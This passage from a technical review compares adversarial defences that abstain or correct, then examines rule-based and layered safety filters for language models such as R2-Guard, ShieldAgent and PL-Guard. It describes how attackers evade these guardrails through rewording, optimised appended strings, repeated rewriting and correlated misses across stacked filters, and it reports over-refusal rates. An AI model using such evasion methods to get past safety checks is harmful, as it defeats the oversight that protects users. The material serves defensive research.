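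Chen and colleagues' clearest case is CCAT, a defence that rejects pictures when the classifier's confidence is low. On handwritten digits, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean pictures and had 75.5% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.4, with rejections counted as successes. But for 99.3% of the test pictures, they found a perturbation no larger than 0.02, one twentieth of that budget, that made CCAT reject the picture. An attacker could therefore make the system unusable by causing it to reject nearly every picture.

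"Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection" proposes penalizing rejections more heavily when the perturbation is smaller, since a classifier should be able to handle tiny changes. The paper's own defence, CPR, searches for a small change to each incoming picture that would alter the classifier's label, and abstains if it finds one. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the best version of CPR fails on 42.9% of pictures when rejecting a perturbed picture never counts as a failure. The rate stays the same when rejecting a picture perturbed by up to a tenth of that limit does count. For CCAT, another defence, the same change in counting raises the failure rate from 72.3% to 100%.

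This answers only part of the objection. It stops an attacker from forcing CPR to abstain with changes of up to a tenth of the budget, which is less than one brightness level. The measure does not penalize abstentions caused by larger changes, so an attacker who uses the whole budget can still force them.

Multi-Shield is much more exposed to an attacker who wants refusals, and its vision-language model, CLIP, is the obvious target. Villani and colleagues report that a direct attack on either of their CLIP models reduces that model's accuracy to 0%. Multi-Shield can give a right answer only when CLIP is also right, so this attack leaves it with no right answers, even with a hardened classifier that would have kept 66.8% accuracy alone. Villani and colleagues suggest adversarially training the vision-language model as future work.

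### When to abstain and when to correct

Abstention makes sense when someone can handle the rejected cases. A hospital can send a rejected X-ray to a radiologist, and a website can hold an upload for review. Both can usually tolerate a delay better than a wrong answer. But attacks are likely to be rare among the rejected cases. If one picture in a thousand is attacked and the system rejects 2% of clean pictures, reviewers will see about 20 false alarms for every attack. At the 10% rate that Melacci and colleagues allow, they will see about 100. An attacker can also flood the reviewers with pictures designed to be rejected.

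Correction suits a system that has to act immediately and has no safe default. A car can slow down if it can't read a sign, but stopping on a motorway may be more dangerous than following a doubtful reading. Correction also needs enough independent evidence to show which model is wrong, so a classifier with a single checker usually has to abstain. COLEP returns a set of possible labels, which is a compromise if the next system can use the set, for example by obeying the lowest speed limit in it.

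A weighted vote can either change the answer or withhold it, because it produces a probability. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a refusal, the expected penalty is lowest when the system answers only if the likelier label has a probability of at least 1 − c. In the earlier worked example, KEMLP corrected a fooled main model, giving "stop sign" a probability of 0.73. It should give that answer if c is 0.5 but abstain if c is 0.25, which raises the threshold to 0.75. However, an attacker can change the probabilities this policy relies on. When the attack also fooled the permissive octagon detector, the vote gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.88, which passes both thresholds.

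## Does the design work for safety filters on language models?

A safety filter, or guardrail, is a classifier that decides whether a request to a language model, or the model's response, is unsafe. Attackers try to evade it by rewording harmful text. Most filters are single networks trained on labelled examples. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) uses a concept pipeline instead. Its concept models score separate kinds of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and a reasoning step combines the scores into one probability that the text is unsafe.

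### Thirty-five categories and 52 rules

R2-Guard takes its category scores from existing filters, with 11 categories from OpenAI's moderation service, 6 from Meta's Llama Guard, 6 from Google's Perspective and 12 from NVIDIA's Aegis. Each category has a direct rule, such as "if the text is about self-harm, it is unsafe". There are also 17 indirect rules that connect the categories. Most are implications, such as "intent to self-harm implies self-harm", and two each make a pair of categories mutually exclusive.

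The direct rules are all permissive, so a category can show that a text is unsafe, but no preventative rule requires an unsafe text to belong to a category. Kang and Li argue that R2-Guard is robust because an attacker has to lower the unsafe score while keeping the category scores consistent with the rules. But all 52 rules hold when every category is false, so an attacker who lowers every score breaks none of them. Melacci and colleagues prevented this in their image classifier by requiring at least one main label.

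### How moderate scores add up

Kang and Li give the example of a passage about a drunken sexual encounter and a woman's wish to hurt herself. The filters score it 0.32 for self-harm, 0.42 for intent to self-harm, 0.45 for sexual content and 0.48 for "unsafe" overall. None of the scores reaches 0.5, so a filter that used the highest one would let the text through.

R2-Guard combines the scores in a Markov logic network, which makes outcomes that break its rules less likely. If the direct rules were unbreakable, the text could be safe only if it belonged to none of the three categories, which has a probability of 0.68 × 0.58 × 0.55, or 0.22. "Safe" would then have a score of 0.52 × 0.22 = 0.11, compared with 0.48 for "unsafe", so the probability of "unsafe" would be 0.81. The indirect rules reduce this figure by making certain combinations less likely. For example, the rule against intent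 to self-harm without self-harm would alone lower it to 0.75. Kang and Li report a smaller rise, from 0.48 to 0.63.

Scores can add up in the same way for harmless text. Suppose a crime story scores 0.3 in five categories (violence according to OpenAI, Llama Guard and Aegis, and threats according to Perspective and Aegis), 0 in the rest and 0.2 for "unsafe" overall. Strong rules raise the probability of "unsafe" to 0.60. The calculation treats the five scores as separate evidence, although all four filters may be reacting to the same sentence. None of the 17 indirect rules connects one company's categories to another's, so R2-Guard can't account for this overlap.

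### Inference and weights

With 35 categories and one verdict, a Markov logic network must add up about 69 billion combinations. R2-Guard's second inference method, a probabilistic circuit, sorts the categories into clusters and handles one cluster at a time, passing the updated probability of "unsafe" to the next. The result is exact if no indirect rule connects two clusters. R2-Guard's indirect rules link the categories into groups of at most four, so an exact calculation would need fewer than 200 combinations.

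The two methods have the same average accuracy score, but the circuit takes 0.006 seconds per text and the full network takes 0.112. The whole pipeline takes 1.35 seconds, compared with 1.34 for Llama Guard alone. These timings appear to come from the first version of the paper, Kang and Li (2024), which combined three filters instead of five. Running the filters in parallel avoids most of the delay but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

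Kang and Li learn the rule weights in two ways. "Real learning" uses labelled texts. "Pseudo-learning" draws random sets of category scores, discards those that contradict the rules, and labels each remaining set unsafe if any of its scores exceeds 0.5. This trains the network to imitate a filter that takes the highest score, so any advantage over such a filter must come from how the rules combine scores.

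### Benchmarks and adversarial prompts

The main measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe and the share of unsafe texts that the filter flags. A perfect filter scores 1. The table shows the average AUPRC over six datasets and the share of harmful prompts caught in a separate test. One attack targets a copy of R2-Guard by adding an optimised string to the prompt. The other uses a language model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly.

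| Filter | Average AUPRC | Caught, unmodified | Caught, added string | Caught, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.772 | 82.4% | 61.2% | 10.1% |
| Aegis (permissive version) | 0.831 | 89.5% | 85.7% | 29.8% |
| Highest category score | 0.833 | 88.3% | 65.6% | 27.8% |
| Logic tensor network | 0.835 | 93.2% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| R2-Guard (circuit) | 0.882 | 100% | 97.3% | 36.9% |

The "highest category score" baseline uses the same filters as R2-Guard, so the rules seem to help. The direct rules alone raise AUPRC only from 0.833 to 0.841, and adding the indirect rules raises it to 0.882. This fits the calculation above, in which indirect rules partly offset the way related scores add up. But Kang and Li don't compare R2-Guard with a logistic regression on the same scores, which could also learn to discount overlapping categories.

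R2-Guard's reasoning step provides much of the gain even with a single filter. On OpenAI's dataset, OpenAI's own filter scores 0.870 alone and 0.907 with the reasoning step. Adding Llama Guard and Perspective brings the score to 0.924. The exact weights of the rules matter little. On the same dataset, the full pipeline scores 0.927 with learned weights and 0.928 with every weight set to 1,000, a value high enough to make the rules practically unbreakable.

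Neither version of the paper gives a false-alarm rate for the threshold of 0.5 used in the attack tests. Those tests contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. R2-Guard's perfect score on unmodified prompts may therefore be partly because it flags text more readily. The trade-off between avoiding false alarms and catching harmful text can be large. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an experiment in which relabelling 19,033 borderline training responses as safe halved a filter's false alarms but lowered the share of unsafe responses it caught by 17 percentage points.

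In a second rewriting attack, R2-Guard catches 58% of prompts, while the paper lists 83.3% for Aegis and 84.8% for the logic tensor network. Both baseline figures match those filters' averages in another table, so they may be misprints. As with KEMLP, attacking a copy of the pipeline also gives weaker evidence than attacking all the component filters together.

### Later filters that use rules or votes

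*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) applies weighted rules to AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as buying products online. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents, and the system groups them by the action they govern. Before the agent acts, the system checks only the rules relevant to that action. The table averages the results over two kinds of attack on the agents.

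| Method | Accuracy | False alarms | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole policy in one prompt | 75% | 7% | 6.5 s |
| GPT-4o, one rule at a time, flag if any is broken | 82% | 17% | 78 s |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 5% | 32 s |

Flagging an action whenever any one rule appears broken catches more violations than using a single prompt, but more than doubles the false alarms. ShieldAgent avoids many of these false alarms by weighting the rules and comparing the probability with and without the action, instead of applying a threshold to the raw probability. It also uses search tools and two specially trained models, so the rules may account for only part of the improvement.

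*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was tested without adversarial rewriting. It uses a language model to estimate the probability that statements such as "the request is harmful" are true, then passes these probabilities to ProbLog, a programming language for uncertain logical rules. PL-Guard acts only on the strongest rule, because many weak ones could otherwise add up to a false violation, as in the crime story. The underlying language model then rewrites its answer if necessary.

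| Method | Harmful requests answered (of 200) | Harmless requests refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44 | 5 |
| Policy added to the prompt | 0 | 83 |
| One language model as judge | 12 | 13 |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 |

Compared with the single judge, PL-Guard prevents 11 more harmful answers but makes 23 more unnecessary refusals. On this mix of requests, it is the better choice if a harmful answer is more than about twice as bad as an unnecessary refusal. Most real requests are harmless, so the extra refusals would matter more in practice. Expanding the rules from 4 statements to 16 reduced both kinds of error, but expanding them to 24 changed neither.

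*ConceptGuard* (2025), unrelated to the backdoor defence of the same name, filters prompts by voting over concepts found inside a small language model. One version caught 78.8% of harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless ones, a rate few services could accept. A small Llama Guard model caught 39.2% of harmful prompts with no false alarms.

### Do stacked filters fail on the same text?

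Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that developers often assume that different safeguards miss different attacks, but rarely measure it. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Two filters that each miss 20% let through 4% if their misses are independent, but 13.6% if the correlation is 0.6.

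Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around a language model and attacked each one with 100 harmful requests. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. A trained guard classifier alone reduced this to 3%, while the next best safeguard only reduced it to 65%. The sets of requests that got past any two safeguards were not measurably more different than the sets that succeeded in two separate attacks on the undefended model. This is partly because some requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence. The full stack of safeguards refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from each safeguard's separate refusal rate.

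A filter can also miss the same harmful requests as the model it protects. In one part of *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the harmful requests that the protected model refused, but only 4% of those the model answered, where a filter is most needed.

Voting may be more useful when the voting models aren't under attack. *Safety in Batches?* (2026) uses a two-out-of-three vote of guard models to grade responses after an attack, and finds the grades comparable to those of a commercial model. The guard models receive the original harmful request instead of the disguised version, which makes their task easier.

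### Single filters have improved too

Over the same period, single filters made gains without explicit rules. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a filter to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Over 13 benchmarks, its average F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms, was 20.84% higher than Llama Guard 3's. In *BELLS-O* (2026), the filter Qwen3Guard detected between 85% and 100% of harmful responses in each of 11 categories, while OpenAI's moderation service detected between 38% and 95%. R2-Guard's published results compare it only with older filters, so its lead over Llama Guard doesn't show that it would beat these newer ones.

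Benchmark scores may also overstate how well any of these filters handles new attacks. Young (2025) tested ten filters in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks and only 33.8% on new ones. Similarly, on TwinSafety, the one dataset that Kang and Li created themselves, R2-Guard scores 0.780, barely above the 0.773 of Aegis alone.

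Rules have a clearer advantage when a policy changes. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that, in tests based on UNESCO's guidelines for education, Microsoft's Azure filter caught 4.9% of violations and Amazon's Bedrock filter caught 23.1%, both without false alarms. R2-Guard lets developers add a category and its rules without retraining the rest of the system, although the new category still needs a model that can recognise it.

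### Text has no small perturbation

Image certificates rely on a small enough change to the pixels leaving the right answer unchanged. Text has no equivalent measure. Researchers usually count edits, and *AdaptDel* (2025) defines edit distance as the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one text into another. But a few edits can reverse the right answer. In one TwinSafety pair, the safe question is where to find the chemical formula and properties of cocaine. Deleting six words turns it into a question about where to find cocaine. A filter with a certificate against any six deletions would have to give both questions the same verdict.

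Conversely, an attacker can rewrite every word of a harmful request and keep its meaning, and the rewritten request would then exceed any useful edit budget. Rewriting can also remove the harm, as in Kang and Li's example of an attack that changes "grab the gun" to "grab the water gun". Some prompts that R2-Guard appeared to miss may therefore have been harmless. In the pixel attacks, the budget is meant to rule out changes that alter the correct label.

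Randomized smoothing works on text, but with a different kind of noise. *AdaptDel* deletes words or characters at random, while *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with similar ones. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers inputs that combine text with continuous data such as images, with a separate limit on changes to each. A developer could smooth a whole rule-based filter, as CARE does with its image pipeline, but the certificate would cover only a limited number of edits.

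*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) defines harmful regions in a classifier's internal representation of text, rather than counting edits, and checks whether the classifier flags everything inside them. All three classifiers tested left parts of these regions unflagged, though a point in such a region may not correspond to a sentence that anyone could write. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses conformal methods, as COLEP does, to bound the risk of harmful output. As with images, an attacker can break the standard conformal guarantee, here by phrasing harmful requests in a new way.
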